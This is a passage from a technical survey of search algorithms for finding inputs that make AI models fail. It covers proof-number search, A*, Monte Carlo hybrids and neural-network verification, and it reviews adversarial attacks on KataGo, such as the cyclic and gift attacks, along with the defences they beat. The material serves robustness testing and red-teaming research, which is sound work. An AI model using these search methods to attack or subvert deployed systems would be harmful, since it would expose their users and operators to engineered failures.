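Where states do merge, loops can make a stored result wrong. For example, a program may count a return to an earlier state as a loss for the tester. If it goes from state E to state H and finds that H leads only back to E, it stores H as a loss. If it later reaches H by a path that has not passed through E, play could continue from H to E, where the tester has a winning input, but the program retrieves the stored loss and does not search further. Game programmers call this the graph-history interaction problem.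 Kishimoto and Müller published the first general and practical solution in 2004. It stores any result that depends on a repetition together with the path on which that result holds.

Even with this correction, loops can prevent df-pn from finishing. Given enough memory, it always finds the answer on a finite graph without cycles. On a graph with cycles, a position's proof number may depend on itself and never fall below the threshold, so the program never expands that position. Kishimoto and colleagues (2012) describe two modifications that seem to avoid this in practice, but at the time nobody had proved that either always works. A tester can avoid loops more easily by limiting the number of turns and treating the number left as part of the position. The same state with three turns left and with two turns left then counts as two positions, so no path can return to an earlier one.

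### Splitting images into regions

There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades, and the mathematics usually treats brightness as continuous, which makes the number infinite. Programs that verify neural networks therefore search regions instead of single inputs. A region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel, and the program might try to verify that the network gives them all the same label.

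Most current verifiers use branch-and-bound, which starts by calculating a cautious bound on how close the network can come to breaking the property anywhere in the region. A positive bound verifies the whole region. If the bound is negative, the verifier runs the network on a suspected counterexample. If the network satisfies the property on that input, the verifier splits the region and calculates tighter bounds for the parts. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the procedure as ending when no unverified parts remain or when it finds a real counterexample.

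Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, work through a small example. The bound for the whole region is −2.1, which is a false alarm. The two halves have bounds of −2 and −1.8, also false alarms. Splitting both halves gives four parts. Two have a bound of 0.4 and are safe, one is a false alarm at −0.3, and the last, at −1.4, contains a real counterexample.

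The verifier can split a region by dividing the range of one pixel, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Many verifiers split on the network's neurons instead. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, outputs max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero, so one part covers positive x and the other covers negative x. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of x for every ReLU, the network is linear within each part and easy to solve exactly, so the search must end. It can still take a long time, because even a network with 512 ReLUs has up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of signs.

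For a tester looking for a failure, every split is an OR node. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that a counterexample exists if and only if at least one part has one. No opponent chooses between the parts, so every unsettled region has a proof number of 1, as with a model that has only one reply to each input. The disproof number is the number of open parts. Reversing the goal doesn't help, because a proof that the property holds has to cover every part, so all the nodes become AND nodes and every disproof number is 1.

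The search forms an and–or tree only if the verifier also compares different ways to split. To prove the property, the verifier needs only one good choice of neuron to split, so that choice is an OR node. It must then verify both resulting parts, so they are children of an AND node. The verifier could in principle use proof numbers to compare neurons by how much work each split would leave.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, make this comparison without proof numbers. In one of the two verifiers they modified, the program selects ten neurons, simulates splits two levels deep for each, and counts how many other neurons each split would settle. If a split settles *a* neurons in one part and *b* in the other, its score is *ab* / (*a* + *b* + 1). A split that settles five in each part scores 2.3, while one that settles nine and one scores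 0.8. Because the simulation is slow, they recommend it mainly near the top of the tree, where a bad choice causes the most repeated work. They report solving up to 57 per cent more problems. The method in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead splits the neurons whose approximations are least accurate at the latest false alarm.

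### Which region to search next

A verifier must also choose which open region to examine next. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a basic algorithm that keeps the regions in a queue. In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first try the regions that seem most likely to contain a violation. A region's score rises as its bound becomes more negative, because the apparent violation is larger, and as the number of splits grows, because the bound is then less likely to be a false alarm. They use these scores in a form of Monte Carlo tree search that gives each region the highest score among its parts instead of their average, which suits a tree made only of OR nodes. On 552 problems, they report speedups of up to 15.2 times on MNIST (handwritten digits) and up to 24.7 times on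 CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

Zhang and colleagues dropped the Monte Carlo part. The simpler of their two methods always follows the branch with the highest score. They compared it with a breadth-first baseline and with αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, allowing 1,000 seconds per problem:

| Network | Problems | Solved breadth-first | Solved by αβ-CROWN | Solved by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
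| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 |
| Photographs, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 |
| Photographs, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 |
| Photographs, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 |

The new order made little difference on the digits but a large one on the photographs. The biggest speedup over the baseline was about 81 times, but the median was only 2.2, and in the worst case the new method took about 50 times as long. Its advantage came mainly from problems that had a counterexample. This makes sense because the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample without checking the remaining regions, as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) notes. If the property holds, the verifier has to check every region, whatever the order.

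These results are encouraging for testers, but bounds guide the search, not proof numbers. The bounds estimate how close each region is to a failure. Calculating them requires access to the network's weights, so a tester who can only send inputs to a model and read the replies can't use them.

### A two-player game on an image

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) turns the search for a misclassified image into a game. It divides an image into features, such as the sky and the grass. One player picks a feature, and the other changes a pixel value in it by a fixed amount τ. The players repeat this until the network gives the wrong label or the image has changed by more than a set distance.

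The fixed step replaces the continuous space with a finite grid, which is a reliable substitute only if the network's label can't change unnoticed between grid points. Wu and colleagues guarantee this with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast an output can change as the image changes. Suppose the correct label scores 0.4 higher than its competitor at some grid point, and the constants for the two labels add up to 20. The label then can't change within 0.4 / 20 = 0.02 of that point.

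If these safe distances are large enough to cover the gaps in the grid, the nearest misclassified grid image is at most half a cell's diagonal further away than the nearest misclassified image on or off the grid. For an image with n pixel values, half the diagonal is τ√n / 2 in Euclidean distance, or 14τ for 28 × 28 pixels. With a safe distance of 0.02, τ could be at most about 0.0014, so each pixel would need about 700 steps between black and white.

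The resulting games are far too large to search in full. Wu and colleagues estimate that the tree has roughly 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) nodes for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for the larger photographs in the ImageNet collection. The time to solve a game grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so they compute upper and lower limits on the safe distance instead. They use Monte Carlo tree search to look for misclassified images as close as possible to the original, each of which sets an upper limit. They raise the lower limit by searching exhaustively to a depth of one change, then two, and so on.

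In the cooperative version, both players try to reach the nearest misclassified image, so all the nodes are OR nodes and proof numbers would again be useless. For one handwritten 4, the method showed that no change smaller than 0.012 could alter the label and that a change of 2.84, more than 200 times as large, could. The early steps of the exhaustive search took minutes, but later ones could take hours.

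In the competitive version, the first player tries to protect the label by choosing the features hardest to attack. The attacker must succeed whichever feature the first player chooses, so these choices are AND nodes. With a yes-or-no goal such as "reach a wrong label within a distance of 1", an image with ten open features would start with a proof number of 10, and the number would fall as the attacker defeated them one by one. Wu and colleagues used alpha-beta search here, and proof-number search would be a natural alternative to test. On a photograph of a ship with ten features, three rounds of their method established that every feature was vulnerable beyond a distance of 1.75 and that at least one was still robust at 0.48.

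## Guiding the search with estimates

Plain proof-number search starts every open leaf at 1, as if one more step would settle it. Testers can often estimate the remaining work better than that. For example, an agent with 40 permitted actions is probably harder to defeat than one with two. The program can start each leaf with such an estimate and pass the estimates up the tree by the usual rules. This can't produce a false proof as long as the estimates are positive and finite, because then only a real win sets a leaf's proof number to 0 and only a real loss sets it to infinity.

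### Where the estimates come from

The easiest estimate is the number of legal moves. If the model moves next and has eight possible replies, the leaf's proof number starts at 8, because the tester will have to beat all eight. If the tester moves next and has 30 possible inputs, the disproof number starts at 30. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes this as a one-step lookahead. The program gets numbers that it would otherwise have only after expanding the leaf, but they don't show which moves are good.

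A tester can also write rules by hand. Suppose an agent fails if it opens a private folder, reads a file there and emails it to a stranger. A conversation in which the agent has done none of these could start at 3, and one in which it has opened the folder could start at 2. If nobody can think of a good rule, a neural network can learn from earlier searches to predict the remaining work.

### Greedy search and A*

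Estimates matter most when the model has a single reply to each input, because without them every unresolved proof number stays at 1. Even with estimates, the program never adds proof numbers, so the root's proof number is the smallest estimate of any open leaf, and the walk down from the root ends at that leaf. This is greedy best-first search, which always expands the leaf that looks closest to a win, regardless of the length of the path to it.

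Greedy search can waste a lot of time on a branch whose estimates are slightly too low. Suppose the tester has 30 inputs at each of five turns. The estimator gives 2 to every unfinished conversation that begins with input A, 5 to the position after input B, and 10 to the positions after the other 28 inputs. The model never fails after A, but it fails one turn after B if the tester picks the right input. The program expands all 27,931 unfinished positions in A's branch before it tries B.

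Adding a cost to each step prevents this. If c(n, s) is the cost of moving from an OR node n to its child s, the proof number of n becomes

pn(n) = min over s of [c(n, s) + pn(s)].

When each input gets one reply, a leaf's total is the cost of the path to it plus the estimated work left. A*, the standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, ranks positions by the same sum. If each turn in the example has a cost of 2, B's total is 2 + 5 = 7. The leaves in A's branch have totals of 4 after one turn, 6 after two and 8 after three, so the program switches to B after expanding only 31 positions.

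A* also finds the solution with the lowest total weight, provided the estimates never exceed the true remaining weight. If every turn has the same weight, this solution is the shortest series of inputs that makes the model fail.

### AO*

When the model can reply in several ways, the solution is a tree rather than a path. AO*, an algorithm from the 1970s, extends A* to this case. In each round it finds the plan, or possible proof tree, with the lowest estimated cost and expands any open leaf in it.

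Gao shows that this freedom to pick any leaf can waste work. Suppose the plan expected to take the least work begins with an input that has two replies, and the tester can't beat one of them. The program may drop the input at once if it expands that reply first, but any work it does on the other reply before then is wasted. AO* can't tell the two replies apart because it estimates only the work needed for a proof. Proof-number search also uses disproof numbers, which direct it to the reply that seems easiest to turn into a loss for the tester.

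Gao combines the two methods in an algorithm called PNS*, which uses edge costs and separate estimates for proofs and disproofs. If all the estimates are 1 and all the costs are 0, it becomes plain proof-number search. If only the disproof costs and estimates are 0, it becomes AO*, so Gao regards AO* as a less informed version of PNS*. PNS* is conjectured to always do at least as well as AO*.

If the model has only one possible reply to each input, every plan is a single line with one open leaf. Both methods then have no choice of which leaf to expand in a plan, so they behave like A*. Disproof numbers can help a tester only where the model has at least two possible replies.

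### Many reactions, few ingredients

Chemistry provides the closest measured case to a tester with many inputs and a model with few replies. To plan how to make a molecule, a program works backwards from the target. It picks a reaction that could produce the molecule, then has to make or buy every ingredient. The choice of reaction is an OR node and the list of ingredients is an AND node. In *Depth-First Proof-Number Search with Heuristic Edge Cost*, Kishimoto, Buesser and colleagues (2019) used 1,550 reaction rules, 1,213 of which had only one ingredient. Generating positions is also slow, as it is with model calls. An earlier chemistry program produced at most several tens of molecules per second, while chess programs generate millions of positions per second.

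They trained a neural network on reactions from US patents to predict the probability P that each rule applies to a molecule. Each step has a penalty of 1 − log P, rounded down and capped at 20. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1 for a rule with a probability of 50 per cent and 5 for one with a probability of 1 per cent. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a route has a low total penalty only if the whole series of steps is plausible.

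The table shows the results for 897 target molecules, with 15 minutes for each. The times are totals for the 483 molecules that every method solved.

| Method | Solved | Time (seconds) | Average steps | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 852 | 18,552 | 5.6 | 21 |
| Plain df-pn | 770 | 20,133 | 227.4 | 2,000 |
| Df-pn, network estimates at the leaves | 619 | 30,822 | 21.1 | 455 |
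| Df-pn, every step costs 1 | 691 | 46,542 | 3.6 | 8 |
| Df-pn, network costs on the steps | 842 | 5,654 | 5.7 | 19 |

Using the network at the leaves was worse than not using it, because the search became greedy. Using it to set the costs of the steps made df-pn 3.6 times faster. That version was 3.3 times faster than Monte Carlo tree search, although it solved ten fewer molecules. The route of 2,000 steps came from plain df-pn, which kept making tiny changes to the molecule, such as turning one double bond into a single bond. A tester who runs df-pn on a chat model without costs or a turn limit would probably get similarly long and aimless conversations.

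*Completeness and Diversity in Depth-First Proof-Number Search with Applications to Retrosynthesis* (Franz, Mogk and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to find many different solutions. Each time the program finds a synthesis route, it marks one of the route's reactions as a loss if reached the same way again, adds a penalty to the proof numbers of the reactions it has used, and continues searching. With 300 seconds per molecule, it solved 41 of 60 molecules, compared with 38 for Monte Carlo tree search. It found fewer routes, a median of 72 per molecule against 396, but they contained more than three times as many different intermediate molecules. A tester could use the same penalties to avoid collecting many versions of one failure.

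Franz and colleagues also supplied the missing proof for one of the two modifications that keep df-pn from running forever on graphs with loops. They showed that if df-pn raises its thresholds in a certain way, it always finds a winning strategy when one exists.

### Networks in game solvers

A network can also be used to select which moves to search. Gao, Müller and Hayward (2017), in *Focused Depth-first Proof Number Search using Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Most Hex positions have about the same number of moves, so proof numbers give little guidance. They trained two networks on 62,853 games between strong programs. One network ranks the moves. The other estimates who is winning, and that estimate determines how many of the top moves the search starts with. As in dynamic widening, the search adds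 the remaining moves if needed, so the final result is still a proof.

The method solved all 32 distinct openings on an 8 × 8 board:

| Method | Positions expanded (millions) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain df-pn | 14.1 | 12.2 |
| Short lists, hand-made ranking | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Short lists, neural networks | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Shortening the lists saved more time than the networks did. The search still wasted a lot of work, since the hardest opening took 1.2 million expansions and the finished solution contained only 188,454 positions. A tester could use a second language model as the ranking network, as long as the program can get more inputs from it when the first ones fail.

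Later game solvers train a network to predict directly how much work a proof will take. A network that predicts the chance of winning can rate two winning moves equally, even if one proof would take a thousand positions and the other a million. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes the proof cost network, which predicts, on a logarithmic scale, the number of positions needed for a solution. It learns from games that the program plays against itself, using the network's current predictions to look for wins that take fewer positions to prove.

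According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), this is part of the strongest method for 7 × 7 Killall-Go, a version of Go that White wins by keeping one group of stones alive. The solver keeps retraining the network on the part of the tree it is searching. It also identifies the area of the board that a proof depends on, called a relevance zone, so that it can ignore moves elsewhere.

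A tester would want a proof cost network to predict the number of model calls, which are likely to be the main expense. If the network predicts logarithms, the program has to convert them back to counts before adding them at an AND node. Nobody seems to have trained such a network for attacks on a language model.

### The chance of winning

Proof numbers measure how much work remains but not how likely it is to succeed. Product propagation instead passes probabilities up the tree, assuming they are independent. At an AND node, the program multiplies the chances of beating each reply. At an OR node, it calculates the chance that at least one input wins, which is 1 minus the product of the chances that each input fails. It then follows the input most likely to win and the reply it is least likely to beat.

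Suppose the tester has a 90 per cent chance of beating each of the two replies to input A, and a 60 per cent chance of beating the only reply to input B. A has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and B has a value of 0.6, so product propagation tries A. Plain proof-number search tries B, because B has only one reply to settle.

The assumption of independence can be badly wrong for a tester. If 30 inputs each have a 10 per cent chance of winning, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance that at least one will. But if they are 30 wordings of the same request, they may all win or fail together, and the true chance could be close to 10 per cent.

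*The Mathematical Game* tested search methods on 200 theorems in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. Proof-number search did worse than product propagation, with or without starting values from the networks. Product propagation proved 138 theorems with a limit of one minute and 500 rounds. Combining it with a Monte Carlo formula raised the total to 144 with four minutes and 4,000 rounds. The weaker result for proof-number search is evidence against using proof numbers in place of probabilities, but it is in some doubt because the paper describes choosing the lowest disproof number at OR nodes and the lowest proof number at AND nodes, which reverses the usual rule. Unless this is a slip in the description or a different convention, the program searched in the wrong order.

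*Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of estimate. It tries inputs in order of w/p, smallest first, where w is the work needed to settle an input and p is the input's probability of winning. Suppose A takes 10 units of work and wins half the time, while B takes 4 units and wins one time in ten. Trying A first takes 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 units on average, and trying B first takes 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. Proof-number search would start with B because it ranks inputs by work alone, which in effect treats the input needing the least work as certain to win.

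On 600 positions from 6 × 6 Go, the combined method took 2.3 seconds on average. Removing either the win rates or the work estimates raised the average to about 20 seconds. This comparison somewhat favors the combined method, because Randall and colleagues had picked positions that it could solve within ten seconds. Their results on empty boards don't have this bias. The combined method solved 5 × 5 Go in 5.3 hours, and neither reduced version finished within 24 hours. On a 5 × 5 Hex board, the combined method took a quarter of a second, compared with 30 seconds for another team's Monte Carlo program and nearly 13 minutes for that team's df-pn.

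The quality of the guidance can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. In *Monte Carlo Game Solver*, Cazenave (2020) used random games to learn which moves to try first. With this ordering, alpha-beta search took 13 seconds to solve the 5 × 5 board in Atarigo, a form of Go in which the first capture wins, but it had not finished after a day without the ordering. PN² took about ten and a half hours, but Cazenave didn't give it the learned ordering, so the test doesn't show which algorithm is better when both use it.

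### Hybrids with Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search already estimates the chance of winning, and Kowalski and colleagues added proof numbers to it. Their program picks the child with the largest value of

v + C√(ln N / n) + K(1 − r/R).

The first two terms are the usual average result and the bonus for rarely tried moves. In the new term, r is the child's rank by proof number at an OR node or by disproof number at an AND node. The best child has rank 1, and tied children share a rank. R is the worst rank, and K sets the weight of the term. Kowalski and colleagues use ranks because a proof number of 100 is not necessarily ten times worse than one of 10, since the program may have explored that branch further. In Lines of Action, their program won up to 96.2 per cent of its games against ordinary Monte Carlo tree search.

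The new term doesn't help when the model has only one reply to each input and the leaves start at 1. All the unresolved inputs then have the same rank and get the same bonus, so the program behaves like ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, except that it avoids inputs already known to lose.

The generalized version, from June 2025, keeps a separate proof number for each player and no disproof numbers. In the earlier version, the opponent tried only to stop the first player from winning and had no preference between a draw and a win of its own. Separate proof numbers fix this and allow more than two players. The change matters less for a tester, because the tested model has no better outcome than avoiding the failure.

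The 2025 version also includes formulas that use the size of the proof numbers. Suppose three inputs have proof numbers of 2, 3 and 50. Ranking gives them bonuses of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, as if 3 were halfway between the other two. One new formula bases each bonus on where the proof number falls between the smallest and the largest, which gives 1, 0.98 and 0.02. None of the formulas was best in every game.

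The program also stores a lower and an upper bound on the score each player can still get from a position. If a tester scores failures from 0 to 10 and one input guarantees at least a 6, the search can drop any input that can reach at most a 5. Two bounds are enough for any number of possible scores, whereas storing separate proof numbers for each score would take much more memory.

With the best settings for each game, the new version beat score-bounded Monte Carlo tree search 77 to 92 per cent of the time in 8 of 11 board games, and 63 to 68 per cent of the time in the other three. These figures are probably a little high, because they come from the same games used to choose the settings. The weight K also needs careful tuning. In one set of Lines of Action games, raising it from 1 to 5 reduced the win rate from 82.5 to 25.9 per cent. In preliminary tests, the method made no visible difference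 in Pentago and did worse than the ordinary version in Connect Four.

These win rates measure how well a program chooses its next move within a time limit, and most games end without a proof from the opening position. A tester needs a complete line that makes a particular model fail, preferably with few model calls, so a hybrid that wins 90 per cent of its games might find no more failures than the ordinary version.

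### Choosing a method

Proof numbers are the best choice when the model has a small set of replies, the size of that set varies between inputs, and a formal rule decides what counts as a failure, as with an agent that has a short list of permitted actions. They are also worth the extra work when the tester wants a strategy that beats every listed reply, or proof that no such strategy exists. If each input has only one reply, the tester should put costs on the steps or use A* directly, since the chemistry results suggest that leaf estimates alone can do harm.

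Averages suit a tester who wants to know which inputs usually work, especially if the replies are random or the failures have scores. The program then doesn't need an answer to every rare reply. However, playing each conversation to the end takes one model call per turn, so a tester with a slow model may prefer to stop early and use an estimate.

A trained adversary, such as those built to beat Go programs, makes more sense when the model takes little compute to run and the tester wants many failures. Suppose training takes a million model calls and the adversary then needs 1,000 calls per failure, while a search needs 50,000. The adversary uses fewer calls in total if the tester wants about 21 failures or more. An adversary doesn't prove anything by itself, but it can suggest inputs to a search that does.

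This advice rests mostly on results from board games, chemistry and theorem proving. Nobody seems to have compared proof numbers, averages and a trained adversary on the same tested model, or measured whether edge costs reduce the number of calls to it. A fair comparison would give each method the same judge and the same number of calls, including those used for training, and count the distinct failures that people confirm.

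## What searches have found in board-game programs

Board games are a fair test of whether a search can find inputs that defeat a strong trained program, because the rules decide who has won and each position allows a limited number of moves. Several searches have found such inputs, but none of the main attacks described here used proof-number search. They used either Monte Carlo tree search combined with training or a filtered form of exhaustive search. Their results show what kinds of weakness exist, but not how well proof-number search would find them.

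### Asking the program for its replies

The best-known attack is on KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) described the attack. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo under the normal rules. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned from its own moves in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

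KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead, and the number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines for each move. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

The adversary also uses a tree search. An ordinary tree search would model the opponent's moves with the adversary's own network, which plays very differently from KataGo, so the adversary's search gets KataGo's replies from KataGo itself. The faster method samples a move from KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it plays with search. The slower method runs KataGo's full search at every node where KataGo is to move, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number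 of visits. If the adversary uses 600 visits and KataGo uses 4,096, a single move could take about 2.5 million visits.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the computer rules then count stones that human players would have removed as dead. When KataGo did search, the adversary's win rate depended heavily on how it predicted KataGo's replies. Against KataGo with 8 visits, it won 15 per cent of games when it sampled the replies and 88 per cent when it simulated KataGo's full search. Giving the adversary more visits did not make up for the inaccuracy of the sampled replies. Even with full simulation, its win rate fell to 8 per cent when KataGo had 16 visits.

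If a tester using proof-number search collects replies from a faster version of the tested model, the proof might fail against the real system. Wang and colleagues' search does not produce proofs, because it treats KataGo's moves as chance nodes.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another, which found a different weakness. The new adversary places a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them with a ring of stones. It then surrounds and captures the ring, which usually decides the game.

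A group of stones in Go survives as long as it has at least one liberty, an empty point next to it. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that when information passes around a group that forms a ring, the network fails to record where that information started, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. In a typical loss of this kind, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

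| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the passing restriction, and the last two are without it. The restriction made little difference, since without it the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. The figure in the last row comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points in either direction. Still, more search is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

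The adversary loses to amateur Go players and ranked at about novice level on a public server. Its strategy usually beats KataGo but does not force a win against every legal reply. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

An expert player on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The strategy might have been harder to learn from a proof tree, which lists exact moves for exact positions, because the reader would have to work out what they have in common.

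Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate 10 per cent because they use a higher figure for KataGo's training compute. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute by Wang and colleagues' estimate, won 94 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits.

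### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it for about 1,155 more chip-days, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

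Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings.

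All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The last column gives the compute used to train each adversary as a share of the compute used to train the program it attacked. Each adversary's total includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
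| Attack positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, last of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The adversary's training compute was 467 per cent of the transformer program's, mostly because it inherited 2,223 chip-days of training from the original adversary. The program trained for only 563 chip-days. The adversary's additional training took about 409 chip-days, less than the program's own. This result is good evidence that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, but it doesn't show that finding the attack from scratch takes little compute.

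The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen and still misjudged slightly different ones, although people find them all about equally easy to handle. In the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

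In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. Whether the trap works depends on the history of the game as well as the stones on the board, so a solver that treated identical boards as the same position could get the result wrong, as with the loops discussed earlier.

These seem to be the latest published attacks on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks its developers began releasing in May 2024, so current versions may be harder to beat.

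### One or two extra stones

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, mostly inside territory that one player already controlled. They checked whether the program misjudged who was winning or chose a losing move.

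The researchers used a stronger program, KataGo with 800 visits, to decide whether a stone was meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed this program's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with a pass. The same trick could also fool the stronger program, which they call the examiner, so they made it consider the best move from the original position as well.

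Each game gave about 600,000 altered positions on average, and running the examiner on all of them would have been very slow. To reduce the work, Lan and colleagues searched each game backwards, because a move that matters late in the game probably mattered earlier too. Once the examiner had found that a move made a difference, they stopped testing that move in all earlier positions.

The second shortcut uses one quick call to the tested program's network to rule out a position without running the examiner on it. Suppose the examiner gives Black a 50 per cent chance of winning before the extra stones are added. For the stones to count as meaningless, its estimate afterwards must be between 40 and 60 per cent. If a successful attack requires the tested program's estimate to differ from the examiner's by at least 50 points, the program's new estimate must be at most 10 per cent or at least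 90. Any position where it falls between those values can be ruled out. This removed more than 99 per cent of the candidates, and the whole method was usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

According to the paper's abstract, adding two stones made KataGo, with 50 visits, play a losing move in 58 per cent of a set of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. But the results table gives 68 per cent for losing moves and 58 per cent for misjudging who is winning. The set contained only 19 games, so 68 per cent is 13 games and 58 per cent is 11. Adding a single stone produced a losing move in four games.

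Lan and colleagues wanted mistakes that a much weaker player could recognise, because a mistake that only a stronger program can recognise may just reflect how hard Go is. They showed 100 examples to three amateurs, who quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of cases. Networks that use search tend to avoid the most obvious blunders. The amateurs recognised all of the bad moves that networks made without search, but only 70 per cent of those made with it.

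Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the board, so the added stones imply that KataGo has just made a pointless move that it would not have chosen. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The objection is strong if the aim is to beat KataGo in a real game. It matters less to a tester who wants to know whether the program evaluates unfamiliar positions correctly, since a person could use it to analyse any legal position.

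One of Lan and colleagues' own experiments supports part of the objection. When they averaged the network's suggestions over two orders of the last few moves, the success rate for losing moves fell from 84 to 58 per cent with one stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. Some of the mistakes therefore depended on which move came last, so a search against a learned board-game program can't safely merge different orders of moves that lead to the same board.

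Lan and colleagues objected in return that the adversary Wang and colleagues first published won only because the computer rules counted dead stones, and that a human referee would have given those games to KataGo. That is true of the passing trick, but the cyclic adversary does capture KataGo's stones.

### Comparisons with perfect play

A program's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against a perfect player. Researchers can compute it exactly in small games but not in Go, where a successful adversary gives only a lower bound. In *Approximate exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Bard and colleagues developed approximate best response, which trains an adversary to come as close as it can to the exact value. Like the attack on KataGo, it uses the target program's policy during the search. In small games, where the exact value could be computed, it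 came reasonably close.

They also ran it against AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games, and got much stronger results in Go than in chess. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90 per cent of its Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when AlphaZero had 800 visits. Much of this success came from how dead stones were scored, so the result has the same weakness as the passing trick.

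To find which of a losing program's moves was the mistake, a tester needs the true value of each position, which a win rate doesn't provide. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses a game in which a short formula gives this value. An attacker has pieces on a board with levels from 0 to K and wins if any piece reaches level K. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets, the defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

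A piece on level i is worth 1/2^(K−i), which is its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The total value of all the pieces, φ, is therefore the average number that would reach the top under random play. If φ is below 1, the defender can always win by destroying the more valuable set. The remaining set is worth less than a half, and moving its pieces up a level doubles its value, so the new total is still below 1. If φ is 1 or more, the attacker can divide the pieces into two sets worth at least a half each, so the total never falls below 1.

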